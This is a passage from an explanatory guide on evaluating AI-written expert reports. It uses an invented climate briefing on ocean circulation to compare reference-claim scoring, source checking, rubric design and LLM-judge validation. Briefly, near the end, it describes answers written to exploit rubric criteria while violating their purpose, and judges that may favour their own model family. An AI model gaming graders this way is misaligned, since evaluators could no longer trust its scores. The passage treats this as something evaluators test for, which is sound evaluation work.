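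The evidence for CLEAR's accuracy is good for some steps and indirect for others. On two tasks with long checklists, checks by people and models found GPT-4o's extracts from the references more than 90% faithful and complete. Qwen's extracts agreed with GPT-4o's at an F1 of 90.1% across four tasks. For the comparison step, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash agreed at a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89, but both could still differ from an expert. The score doesn't separate extraction errors from the writer's errors, so if Qwen overlooks the paragraph on salinity, the briefing loses the mark.

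### Thirty claims against twenty

An evaluator can also split both texts into single claims and compare those. In an invented example, the reference briefing on the AMOC contains 20 key claims and the candidate's contains 30. Of the candidate's claims, 14 match the reference, 2 contradict it and 14 are about things it does not mention.

recall = 14 / 20 = 0.70  
precision = 14 / 30 = 0.47  
F1 = 0.56

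A claim that is missing from the reference may still be true, so the low precision doesn't show that more than half of the claims are wrong. Suppose the service gives the 14 new claims to oceanographers, who find 11 of them true and relevant. Precision for the same text is then (14 + 11) / 30 = 0.83, and only five claims are at fault. This figure is much closer to accuracy than the first, which measured how closely the report resembled one specialist's selection.

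The correction also changes which candidate wins. A rival briefing with 20 claims, of which 13 match the reference and seven are false, has a precision of 0.65. It beats the first candidate before the oceanographers check the new claims and loses afterwards. Reference-based precision therefore most penalizes writers who know more than the reference contains. Experts are most needed to check claims that are missing from the reference, because the automatic comparison can't determine whether those claims are true.

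Recall also gives every missing claim the same weight. If the two contradictions concern different reference claims, the six unmatched claims are two that the candidate got wrong and four that it left out. One of the four might be the objection that a better calculation of the heat flows does show a weakening, and another might be the year in which the RAPID array began operating. Omitting either lowers recall by 0.05, although only the first would change an official's mind. Specialists can fix this by weighting the claims by importance before they see any candidate's text.

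The count also depends on how finely the software splits the sentences. "The AMOC weakened by 0.95 Sv per decade at 26°N" could be one claim, or separate claims about direction, size and place. If the software splits each of the 14 matching claims in two and leaves the others whole, precision rises from 0.47 to 28/44, or 0.64. Using the same splitting rules for every candidate reduces this problem, but a model that packs several facts into each sentence may still get a different count from one that writes short sentences. A fixed checklist avoids this problem for recall, because the specialists have already decided what counts as one item.

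### Treating the reference as a competitor

Another way to avoid penalising new material is to let a text beat the reference. Earth-Silver's win rate does this, and so does the score that Xu and colleagues devised for Earth-Gold, in which GPT-4 ranks a model's three answers to each request together with the reference. If the reference comes in place i, the retention rate is

r = (i − 1) / 3,

so a reference in second place gives r = 1/3, because one answer beat it. Software then computes the average similarity s between each answer's embedding and the mean of all three, and the final score is

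r / (10 × (s − 0.9)).

If the answers are identical, s is 1 and the score equals r. The score is twice r when s is 0.95 and five times r when s is 0.92. Xu and colleagues wanted to reward the divergent thinking they associate with human scientists.

The bonus for variety can outweigh quality. Llama-3.1-8B had a retention rate of 8.0%, the second lowest of the 11 models, but its answers varied so much that it came fifth overall with 0.33. Grok-3 beat the reference more than twice as often, at 17.2%, but scored only 0.27. Variation between attempts may indicate a wide range of ideas or just an unreliable model. An official who receives only one briefing does not benefit if two other attempts would have been quite different.

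Retention is the more useful half, but it has weaknesses too. GPT-4 wrote the references and ranks the answers, and the ranking criteria (depth and innovation) do not include factual accuracy. A bold proposal built on a false account of earlier work could rank above a sound reference. The reference also comes from one paper's account of its field, so it may be easy to beat. For the climate service, a comparison with a specialist's briefing would be more informative, if someone first checked both texts for errors.

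### Checking claims against their sources

If there is no reference, an evaluator can still check whether a report's own sources support it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, argue that expert reports need this kind of checking throughout, because systems that write them rely on documents they have retrieved. The procedure is similar to the claim comparison above. A model or a person

1. splits the report into claims;
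2. finds the source cited for each one;
3. opens the source and locates the relevant passage;
4. decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it;
5. reports the share of claims with support, and lists the others.

Many sentences have no citation of their own because they continue a point from the sentence before. According to the *DEER* slides, the test's software traces an uncited claim back to earlier text and uses the source it finds there, or marks the claim as unsourced if it finds none. The test then uses the results for individual claims in its scores for the whole report.

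Source checking catches invented references, miscopied figures and conclusions stronger than the source supports. In Gemini's AMOC draft, it should have caught the sentence that cited a single reference for claims about two kinds of study, and probably the sentence about a scientific consensus. Readers who judge a report by its writing could easily miss these faults. Claude Opus 4.5's DEER reports, written without extended reasoning, scored 7.90 for format and style but 2.33 for integrating information.

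A supported claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date. A briefing can also draw a conclusion from several sources that appears in none of them. If it correctly cites the RAPID trend and its p-value and then concludes that the AMOC is stable, every citation passes even if the conclusion doesn't follow. The checker would also have to assess the reasoning, and Han and colleagues warn that model judges may miss errors that take specialist knowledge to notice.

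The largest gap in this check is omissions. It covers only the claims in the report, so it can't detect missing ones. For example, a briefing based entirely on the paper by Terhaar and colleagues might state that the AMOC shows no decline since the 1960s, explain the method based on heat flows and cite the paper after every sentence. It would score 100% because all its claims have support, even if it never mentioned that Rahmstorf and Caesar dispute the method. The official would come away believing that the question is settled. A writer can even raise the score by cutting difficult claims and staying close to one source.

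To find omissions, the evaluator needs a list of expected content that does not come from the report. *AnalystBench*, a set of 20 professional report-writing tasks, combines checks of whether claims are supported by the supplied documents with quality checklists that experts validated. On the checklists, GPT-5.1 scored above 90% for executive summaries but only 25% to 40% on long tasks that required synthesizing a lot of material. A briefing on a disputed question resembles those long tasks, so the service should check more than citations.

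### When no single reference can exist

Every method that uses a reference depends on the reference being right. On the AMOC, two competent specialists could write conflicting references. If the service used a briefing based on Terhaar and colleagues, it would mark contradictions in a candidate that reported a weakening, and if it used one based on Rahmstorf and Caesar, it would mark them in a candidate that reported no decline. Averaging the two scores would favour neither view, but it could give a one-sided briefing about the same mark as one that explained the dispute.

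Chandak and colleagues suggest listing as many distinct valid answers as possible when a question has more than one. This works for alternatives, such as several suitable instruments for measuring salinity, but less well for a dispute, because a briefing that perfectly matches one side's answer would get full marks. A better reference describes the disagreement in terms that both sides could accept as accurate. Each finding and the objection to the heat-flow calculation become separate items, and a briefing must include them all for full recall.

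This depends on specialists agreeing about what the dispute is and which positions deserve space, which they sometimes don't. A text negotiated by a group, like the AMOC assessment that 13 climate scientists revised, is a safer reference than one person's briefing, but it still represents that group's judgement. When specialists agree on what a briefing should do but not on what it should conclude, a rubric written without a reference is a better choice.

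References also go out of date. A reference from 2024 would contain neither the paper by Terhaar and colleagues nor the reply to it, so a candidate that reported both would lose precision despite being more up to date. Each reference therefore needs a date, and the service should either tell candidates to use only evidence published by then or have a specialist update the reference before each round. A specialist should also read every contradiction before it counts against a candidate, because in a changing field some contradictions will be errors in the reference.

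## Writing a rubric that captures quality

Oceanographers who disagree about whether the AMOC has slowed could still agree on a rubric that requires a briefing to describe the heat-flow study, report the objection to it and state how certain its own conclusion is. The climate service could then grade every candidate on those points without deciding which side is right.

### Forty points for a briefing

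In this invented rubric for the AMOC briefing, the first eight criteria are worth 40 points in total, and the last two deduct points. The right-hand column shows one report's marks.

| Criterion | Points | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives the RAPID trend at 26°N since 2004 as a weakening of about 1 Sv per decade | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Explains that this trend is not statistically significant, and that this does not show stability | 5 | 5 |
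| 3. States that Terhaar and colleagues found no decline since the 1960s | 6 | 0 |
| 4. States that Rahmstorf and Caesar dispute the heat-flow calculation behind that finding | 6 | 0 |
| 5. Separates whether the AMOC is slowing from whether people are the only cause | 6 | 6 |
| 6. Reaches a conclusion that follows from the evidence it presents, and states how sure it is | 6 | 6 |
| 7. Gives a reference for every finding | 4 | 4 |
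| 8. Explains technical terms that an official would not know | 2 | 2 |
| 9. Reverses a study's finding | −8 | −8 |
| 10. Cites a source that does not exist | −6 | 0 |

If wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 when the report fits the description and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = (sum of all wᵢ × mᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ).

The report in the table claims that Terhaar and colleagues found a decline, the opposite of their result. This error makes the two papers seem to agree, so the report describes no dispute and misses criterion 4 as well as criterion 3. It earns 28 points and loses 8, for a score of (28 − 8) / 40 = 0.50.

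A thinner report might meet only criteria 3, 4, 5 and 8. It explains the dispute correctly and in plain language but leaves out the RAPID measurements, references and a conclusion. It earns 20 points, loses none and also scores 0.50. An official would notice the missing conclusion and could send the report back. The report with the reversed finding looks finished, so the official would have no reason to doubt it.

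The formula scores these reports equally because it is compensatory, meaning that points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another.

### When one error should fail the report

Under a conjunctive rule, a report passes only if it meets every essential criterion and has no disqualifying faults. If the service makes criteria 3 and 4 essential and 9 and 10 disqualifying, the thin report passes, and the one with the reversed finding fails whatever else it gets right.

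PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) includes in its index of medical tests, has a system work through 100 cases in patient records. Each case has about seven checkpoints, and the system must pass all of them to succeed on the case. A system with an independent 90% chance of passing each checkpoint would succeed on only 48% of seven-checkpoint cases (0.9⁷).

Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader is right 95% of the time on each criterion, and its errors are independent, a rule that requires a report to pass all ten AMOC criteria would fail a flawless report 40% of the time. With four criteria, it would do so 19% of the time. The service should therefore keep the list of essential criteria short and have a specialist read the relevant passage before failing a report.

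Capping the score is a compromise. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, includes maximum scores and "non-compensation rules" among its standard repairs. If a reversed finding capped the AMOC score at 0.40, the misleading report would rank below the thin one, and the service would still have a score for every candidate.

A threshold on the total is another option, but it solves a different problem. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, give each case 30 yes/no criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets s of them scores

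max(0, s − 9) / 21,

so nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn 0.05 and twenty earn 0.52. To set the threshold, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The average was 10.19 criteria out of 30. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' own answers would have scored zero.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, which met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria but had threshold scores of only 17.8% to 32.9%. They call this a persistent gap in coverage, but most of it results from the formula, which would give a score of 31.6% to a model that met 52.1% of the criteria on every case. The threshold would not catch a reversed finding either, because an answer can meet 25 criteria and still contain one dangerous instruction. Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

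### Who writes the criteria

OpenAI had physicians write the criteria for HealthBench, its test of how well models answer health questions. The company's announcement, *Introducing HealthBench*, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed and that the test contains 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct criteria, about ten per conversation.

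*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 101 research requests on subjects from history to consumer advice. People wrote every criterion without help from a model. One person drafted a request and its criteria, another sent them back until they were good enough, and a third independently made the last changes. In the paper's illustration, a draft criterion gives one point if the answer talked about "different stuff like politics". The final version requires at least five areas of society, includes examples and is worth five points.

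The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. The writers were experts in a loose sense. They had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and were skilled at designing tasks, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subjects they chose, though they knew them. The climate service would need oceanographers, since a generalist might not know that anyone disputes the heat-flow calculation.

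A cheaper approach is to extract criteria from articles that experts have already written. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for 132 tasks in four stages.

1. A language model reads an expert article and drafts a task with criteria.
2. A model grades the article itself against the draft. If the article meets fewer than 90% of the criteria on information or on analysis, the first model starts again.
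3. Annotators remove redundant or illogical criteria and clarify the wording.
4. Specialists check that each criterion is essential to the task and consistent with the article.

The specialists spent over 400 hours on 9,430 criteria, or about two and a half minutes on each. That is roughly three hours per task, compared with 28 hours for *ResearchRubrics*.

| Rubric set | Tasks | Criteria | Who wrote them | Points per criterion |
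|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | Physicians | −10 to 10 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | Generalists with technical training | −5 to 5 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 9,430 | A model, then annotators and specialists | 1 |
| ClinConsensus | 2,500 | 30 per case | Physicians | 1 |

### What the scores showed

In the first tests, the best system met 45.4% of the criteria in *DeepResearch Bench II* and scored 67.7% on *ResearchRubrics*. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reports that a newer system from the Chinese company Meituan scored 51.35% and 79.83%, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 61.95% on *DeepResearch Bench II*. Part of the gain on *DeepResearch Bench II* may come from a different judge, because Li and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro and the Meituan team used GPT-5.5. *MeditronFO* (2026) warns against comparing HealthBench scores from different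 graders for the same reason.

Scores for each type of criterion are more useful to a buyer than the total. The top system in Li and colleagues' first test met 89% of the criteria on presentation, 50% on analysis and 40% on information. In *ResearchRubrics*, the most common failures were on criteria for things that the request did not mention but a well-informed reader would expect. Where a task had such criteria, they made up 45% to 49% of its failures on average. Criterion 4 is of this kind, because an official who asks whether the AMOC is weakening will not think to ask for the objection to the heat-flow study.

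In medicine, models now outscore physicians on some rubrics. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with their work. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had physicians from the matching specialty answer every case, with web access and no time limit. The best system, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians running GPT-5.4, outscored them. In *ClinConsensus*, all 11 models met a larger share of the criteria than the physicians' 34%, even though a stricter grader marked the models.

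These results could mean that the models gave better answers, or that a rubric favours answers that spell everything out, since a physician may leave out what a colleague would take for granted. HealthBench Professional partly corrects for this by deducting 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The adjustment suits chat, but the service could not copy it, because a briefing of the requested 1,500 words has about 9,000 characters and would lose around 20 points.

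*InclusionMed* dropped the original HealthBench because its scores separated eight current models poorly, and kept HealthBench Professional. On the newer test, the ten highest-ranked models in the *InclusionMed* index all did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, a difference that a single total score would have hidden.

### General or task-specific criteria

Criteria 7 to 10 in the AMOC rubric would suit almost any briefing, while the first four suit only this one. General criteria are easy to reuse and make scores comparable across topics, but they can't require a particular finding. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that doesn't correlate at all with the list's scores. This is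 a worst case and doesn't show how well general rubrics usually work, but it does explain why a fixed list is riskier when reports are more varied.

Most of the recent benchmarks combine general and specific criteria. *DEER* has 101 general items, and specialists add written guidance for each task. In *ClinConsensus*, about 42% of the criteria each apply to only one case, and many of the rest concern safety or communication and recur across cases. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) began with seven universal criteria and additional criteria for each type of request. Expert reviewers reduced these to five general criteria and moved the specific requirements into separate yes/no checks.

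Criteria for a type of report fall between the two. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects the analyses that experts repeatedly include when they write about the same kind of subject, and turns them into checks. A climate service could do the same for its briefings on disputed trends, requiring each to cover the direct measurements, the indirect evidence, the main objection and the separate question of cause. An oceanographer or a glaciologist would then only need to fill in the findings for each topic.

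### Partial credit and penalties

A grader can mark each criterion as met or not met, or also allow "partially met" for half the points. Sharma and colleagues compared the two methods, counting partial verdicts as "not met" in the yes/no version. Under yes/no marking, a report therefore earns nothing for a partly met merit and loses nothing for a partly committed fault. Their sample rubric about social media gives 5 points for covering five areas of society and 3 for mentioning regulation, and takes off 4 for sweeping claims without citations. A report that covers the areas, ignores regulation and partly commits the fault scores (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.38 with partial credit and 5 / 8 = 0.63 without it.

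Model judges agreed with people considerably more often on yes/no verdicts than on three-way verdicts that allowed partial credit. Some of the difference comes from chance agreement, which is higher with two choices than with three. But partial credit did not change the order of the three systems in the test, so it added little there. If a criterion can be partly met, the service can split it. For example, "Gives the RAPID trend" could become separate criteria for the trend's size, place and period, as long as the three together are worth the original five points.

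Penalties need care because one mistake can count twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding after treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user at once to call for emergency help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned only the fluids, so it scored (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowered the score by 20 points before division, 10 unearned and 10 deducted.

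That may be right for an emergency, but the rubric's writer should choose it deliberately. In the AMOC rubric, a report that reverses the finding also can't meet criteria 3 and 4, so it loses 20 points, half of the total, rather than the listed 8.

The treatment of negative scores also affects an assistant's average. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero, which makes a harmful answer count the same as a useless one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes HealthBench's official procedure as averaging the scores first and limiting only the mean to the range from 0 to 1. An assistant that scored −0.12 on one conversation and 0.80 on another would average 0.40 by the first method and 0.34 by the official one.

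### Points for a mention

Li and colleagues criticise a HealthBench criterion that reads "Briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants." A grader who doesn't know paediatrics can only check that the answer lists some causes, so a confident wrong answer gets the points. Similarly, if criterion 1 in the AMOC rubric were "Discusses the RAPID measurements", a report that wrongly described the trend as a strengthening would pass.

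Their remedy is to state the expected content in the criterion itself. One of their examples requires a report to say that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match, whereas a weaker criterion would require only "reasons for labor loss". They also give each important number its own criterion.

This makes grading easier, but it brings back some problems of grading against a reference. *DeepResearch Bench II* takes each task's criteria from one article, so a report that reaches the same conclusion from other sound evidence loses marks, and the article's mistakes can become requirements. Criteria 3 and 4 are neutral because they specify only what each paper found or disputes.

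### Missing and dependent criteria

A grader who follows the AMOC rubric exactly would not penalize a report for inventing a date for the AMOC's collapse, because no criterion covers that error. Chen and colleagues argue that naming what a judge should look for also permits the judge to ignore everything else.

In JudgmentBench, a set of expert legal tasks, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the known order of quality, while comparing the texts in pairs gave 0.91. Flawed individual criteria may explain part of this gap. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) mentions a method that removes items on which model judges disagree, and on JudgmentBench this brought the scores closer to human ones. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason for the service to have someone read a few pairs of briefings in full and check that the rubric scores the better one higher.

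Adding up points also assumes that the criteria are independent, and they often aren't. The report with the reversed finding mentions Rahmstorf and Caesar's work on heat flows, so a lenient grader might give it credit on criterion 4 even though it gets the dispute wrong. The service can prevent this by counting criterion 4 only when the report also meets criterion 3.

### Criteria written by models

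Having a model write the whole rubric would save the specialists' time but would probably make the grading less accurate. On RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult comparisons between answers described by Chen and colleagues, replacing model-written criteria with human ones made the judges 27% more accurate on average. The models' criteria focused on visible features such as format and length and missed unstated requirements such as safety. Giving the models more computing time did not fix this.

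A poor rubric can be worse than none. In another experiment in the survey, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a carelessly generated one.

These results concern criteria that nobody corrected. Li and colleagues also started from model drafts, but they gave the model an expert article to work from and had specialists revise the criteria. Sharma and colleagues object that people who review a model's criteria may accept its idea of what matters and correct only the details. The service could guard against this by having an oceanographer write down the five or six most important points before seeing any draft.

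### Wording that moves the grade

Small changes to a criterion can alter the verdicts. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a few short examples to each criterion brought model judges slightly closer to people. But when a model expanded the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, the judges' agreement with people, measured by the F1 score averaged over the two verdicts, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The longer wording probably shifted the meaning or emphasis of the criteria.

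Han and Kim tested a more careful kind of rewriting in October 2026. Five model judges from three developers graded texts against an existing rubric. For each quality the rubric covered, Han and Kim found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had a model clarify only those. They used no human grades to choose or edit the clauses. As a control, the same model edited an equal number of other clauses.

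On a set of news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069 on a chance-corrected scale, and the control edits produced almost none of this gain. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations from HealthBench and on a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the researchers' criteria. So even if the service clarifies its rubric until two model judges agree, it will still need an oceanographer's grades to check whether the judges' grades are right.

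A criterion's wording may also influence a judge more than the report does. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance on both HealthBench and *ResearchRubrics*. This result alone doesn't show that wording sways the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Reports will usually fail a criterion that requires an exact dose, for example, and anyone could guess that from its text.

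Their follow-up experiments are more worrying. They tested 493 pairs of answers, with one answer meant to satisfy a HealthBench criterion and the other to violate it, and the judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a similarly small model wrote the reversed texts, so some pairs may not have been true opposites. A stronger judge would probably do better. The test is easy to repeat with any judge, and a service considering penalties for reversed findings should run it.

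### Testing a rubric before use

Roy and colleagues audit a rubric in four ways. They check

- structure: whether each criterion measures one thing, doesn't contradict itself, has a clear scope and is concrete enough to check from the text;
- reliability: whether different judges, repeated runs and paraphrased criteria give similar scores;
- fit with preferences: whether the rubric helps a judge choose the answers that people chose;
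- resistance to cheating: how often an answer written to exploit a criterion gets a high score.

In a comparison of six methods of producing general rubrics, none was best on every measure. The method whose rubrics gave the highest agreement among judges was not the most resistant to cheating. To test that resistance, one model writes an answer that should score well while violating the criterion's purpose, and another model checks whether it does both. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. Repairs to the wording, such as caps and clauses stating what not to reward, lowered this only to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement among judges.

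Roy and colleagues built their audit for general rubrics and for answers to everyday requests, but the service could adapt it to a single briefing.

1. Two oceanographers grade the same few reports separately, then rewrite any criterion that they read differently.
2. They grade a good briefing by a specialist who had no part in the rubric. If it scores badly, the criteria probably reflect their authors' habits. Li and colleagues' 90% check is weaker, because they grade the article from which the criteria came.
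3. They damage a good briefing on purpose, by reversing one finding or deleting the objection, and confirm that the score falls by as much as it should. *RubricAtlas* used deletions of this kind to test its checks for completeness.
4. They ask a model to write a bad briefing that meets as many criteria as possible. If it scores well, they add a penalty or a cap.

As with reference claims, the oceanographers should set the weights before they see any candidate's report.

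### What a rubric can detect that a reference can't

Unlike a single reference, a rubric can accept both a briefing that concludes a slowing is very likely and one that concludes the question is open, provided each reports the dispute fairly and justifies its confidence. It can also penalize a reversed finding more than a missing date and cover qualities that a comparison of claims misses, such as whether an official could follow the text. If new evidence appears, an oceanographer can change one criterion without changing the rest.

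Rubrics and references both handle unforeseen content poorly. Neither gives credit for a true and important new finding, and a rubric also misses an unexpected false claim unless a broad penalty happens to cover it.

Both are also weak on the argument as a whole. Criterion 6 requires a conclusion that follows from the evidence presented, and the report with the reversed finding met it because its reasoning was sound, even though one of its premises was false. To judge that criterion, a grader has to read and weigh the entire report, which is close to the unstructured judgement that rubrics are supposed to replace. *RubricAtlas* leaves the validity of arguments out of its score because its general rules for judging validity need more testing. A report could also meet all eight positive criteria and score 1.00 while spending a thousand words on the RAPID array and one sentence on the dispute.

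## Letting a model do the grading, and checking it

If the climate service grades a briefing from each of five candidates on each of 20 topics, using ten criteria, someone has to give 1,000 verdicts, and give them again whenever a developer releases a new version. Research benchmarks need far more. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of reports on financial questions, applied each of its 14,450 criteria to ten reports, which makes 144,500 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a specialist would need about 2,400 hours. The people who run such tests therefore usually have a model apply the rubric, and some have specialists check a sample of its verdicts.

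### Model judges in climate science

In *CLIMATEAGENT*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced a system of the same name that downloads climate data, analyses it and writes up the results. They tested it on 85 tasks, such as mapping extreme rainfall or tracking a typhoon. For each task, GPT-4o compared the text and figures with an expert's reference report and marked readability, scientific rigour, completeness and visual quality out of 10. ClimateAgent averaged 8.32, compared with 6.27 for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and 3.26 for a simpler system running on GPT-5.

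The largest gaps hardly depended on the judge. On tropical cyclones, the GPT-5 system scored 0.00 on a scale that starts at 1, apparently because its programs crashed before producing a usable report, a failure any grader would have noticed. On atmospheric rivers, however, ClimateAgent scored 7.32 and Copilot 6.78, and a difference that small is meaningful only if GPT-4o grades roughly as a specialist would. Li and colleagues justify using it as the judge by citing three earlier studies, including one by Hada and colleagues that tested judges in several languages. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that judges agree strongly with each other but only weakly with people.

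In *ClimAgent*, GPT-4o again marks each solution out of 10 on four qualities. As a check, five senior PhD students in climate science and related fields marked 100 randomly chosen solutions by the same standards, without knowing where the solutions came from. The students' overall average was 8.94 and GPT-4o's was 8.89. On each of the four qualities, the averages differed by 0.08 or less.

The averages show that GPT-4o scored ClimAgent's solutions about as high as the students did, but not that they agreed about any particular solution. If the students give two solutions 9 and 7 and the judge gives them 7 and 9, both average 8, but the judge ranks the solutions in the opposite order. Because all 100 solutions came from ClimAgent, the check can't show whether GPT-4o ranks different systems correctly.

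### How to check a judge

A better check takes the same kind of data and compares individual verdicts.

1. Draw reports at random from every candidate and every kind of topic, including some by models from the judge's own developer.
2. Have at least two specialists, and preferably three, grade the same reports separately. They should not know which model wrote a report or what the judge and the other specialists decided.
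3. For each criterion, compute the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between the judge and each specialist, and between each pair of specialists.
4. Compare the two. If specialists agree with each other at 0.6, a judge that agrees with them at 0.55 is doing nearly as well as another specialist would.
5. Look for errors that mostly go in one direction.
6. Read the reports on which the judge and the specialists disagreed, since some of the mistakes will be the specialists' own.

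Kappa for a single criterion can be very unstable in a small sample. Suppose only one of 30 reports fails a criterion and the judge grades the other 29 correctly. Kappa is then 1 if the judge catches the failure and 0 if it misses it. Pooling similar criteria helps, as does looking at the raw counts.

The comparison in step 4 is misleading if the judge is compared with the average of several people's ratings while a specialist is compared with one colleague. Individual errors partly cancel out in an average, so the judge has an easier test. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, judges correlated with individual raters at 0.418 on one criterion, below the 0.474 between two people. Against the average of three raters, the same judges reached 0.519 and appeared to beat the humans. A fair comparison uses the same target for both, for example by holding out one of three specialists and scoring both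 that person and the judge against the other two.

Step 5 needs three separate calculations. To measure leniency, the evaluator takes the criteria that the specialists marked as failed and counts how many the judge marked as passed. In the invented table of 100 criteria near the start, that was 10 out of 20.

To test whether the judge scores longer reports too high, the evaluator subtracts the specialists' score from the judge's score for each report and checks whether the difference grows with word count. A correlation between the judge's scores and length would not be enough to show this bias, because the longer reports may be better.

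Favour towards the judge's own model family can be calculated the same way. Suppose a judge from Google gives Gemini's briefings an average of 0.78 where specialists give 0.70, and gives everyone else's 0.68 where specialists give 0.65. It overscores Gemini by 0.08 and the others by 0.03, so its favour towards Gemini is 0.05. The judge's scores alone can't reveal this. In *ClimAgent*, GPT-4o gave its own unaided solutions an average of 6.29 on the older problems, compared with 6.41 for DeepSeek-R1's and 6.45 for Qwen3-235B's. That doesn't look like favouritism, but ruling it out would require specialists' marks for the same solutions.

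### Where judges do about as well as specialists

Model grading had a favourable result in law, on a test with criteria designed with model judges in mind. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 649 legal questions in Chinese, some from real users and some in the style of the bar examination. Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria for them. Each criterion had to test one requirement, allow only a yes or a no, and make sense to someone who had read only the answer.

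To check the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, three legal experts graded six models' answers to a sample of 50 questions. The judge's verdict matched an expert's on 79.36% of the criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589.

Checking the judge cost about $221, or roughly $1.50 per question per expert, compared with about $154,000 for writing the reference answers and criteria. But the $1.50 seems to have covered all six answers to a question. With an average of 19 criteria per question, that is about 114 verdicts, and at $20 an hour, $1.50 would pay for less than five minutes of work. Hurried verdicts are a poor standard for checking the judge, and carefully reading one 1,500-word briefing takes longer than five minutes, so the climate service should expect to pay far more.

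Luan and colleagues also made the comparison in step 4. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) gave verdicts on 4,052 pairs of a criterion and a report. Two analysts agreed 81.1% of the time on average (kappa 0.622), while a model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time (kappa 0.694).

Analysts agreed more with the models than with each other, as one would expect if the models made fewer mistakes. Suppose each analyst is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent. Two analysts then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of verdicts, while a judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with each of them on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. The real figures are close to these. This doesn't prove that the judges were right that often, since mistakes may not be independent, but it does suggest that they are competent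 substitutes for an analyst on this task.

The result covers yes-or-no criteria that language models wrote from the reports themselves. For the final test, Luan and colleagues kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed about it on all ten reports, which left 3,687 of the 14,450. They then dropped 1,087 that failed to separate the reports, nearly all because every report passed. The remaining criteria are easy to apply consistently, but the filter could well remove one such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence", on which careful readers sometimes differ. The researchers acknowledge that a surviving criterion is reproducible and informative but not necessarily correct.

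They also ran two checks that the climate service could copy cheaply. In one, they asked the same judge the same questions three times, and its verdicts differed on 9% of criteria. Verdicts differed most often on criteria about insight (10%) and least often on those about following instructions (7%). Each prompt contained around a hundred criteria, and giving the judge fewer at a time might make its verdicts more consistent.

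The other check was whether judges favoured reports from their own model family. Removing the Gemini judge left Google's product in third place, and removing the GPT judge only made ChatGPT swap places with Qwen, which had been 0.04 points behind. This is mildly reassuring about the ranking, but less so about using one of these judges alone, because a criterion counts only when all the judges agree. If a biased judge passes its own family's report and the others don't, the criterion drops out.

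### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Agreement between judges is much easier to measure than agreement with specialists, so researchers often report it as evidence of reliability. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) tested how good that evidence is. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded writing by 32 models on 100 tasks at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 gradings. Temperature controls how much a model's output varies at random.

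The three judges put the 32 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Their scores for individual texts agreed less closely, with a correlation of 0.72. The intraclass correlation, which also falls when one judge consistently marks harder than another, was 0.67.

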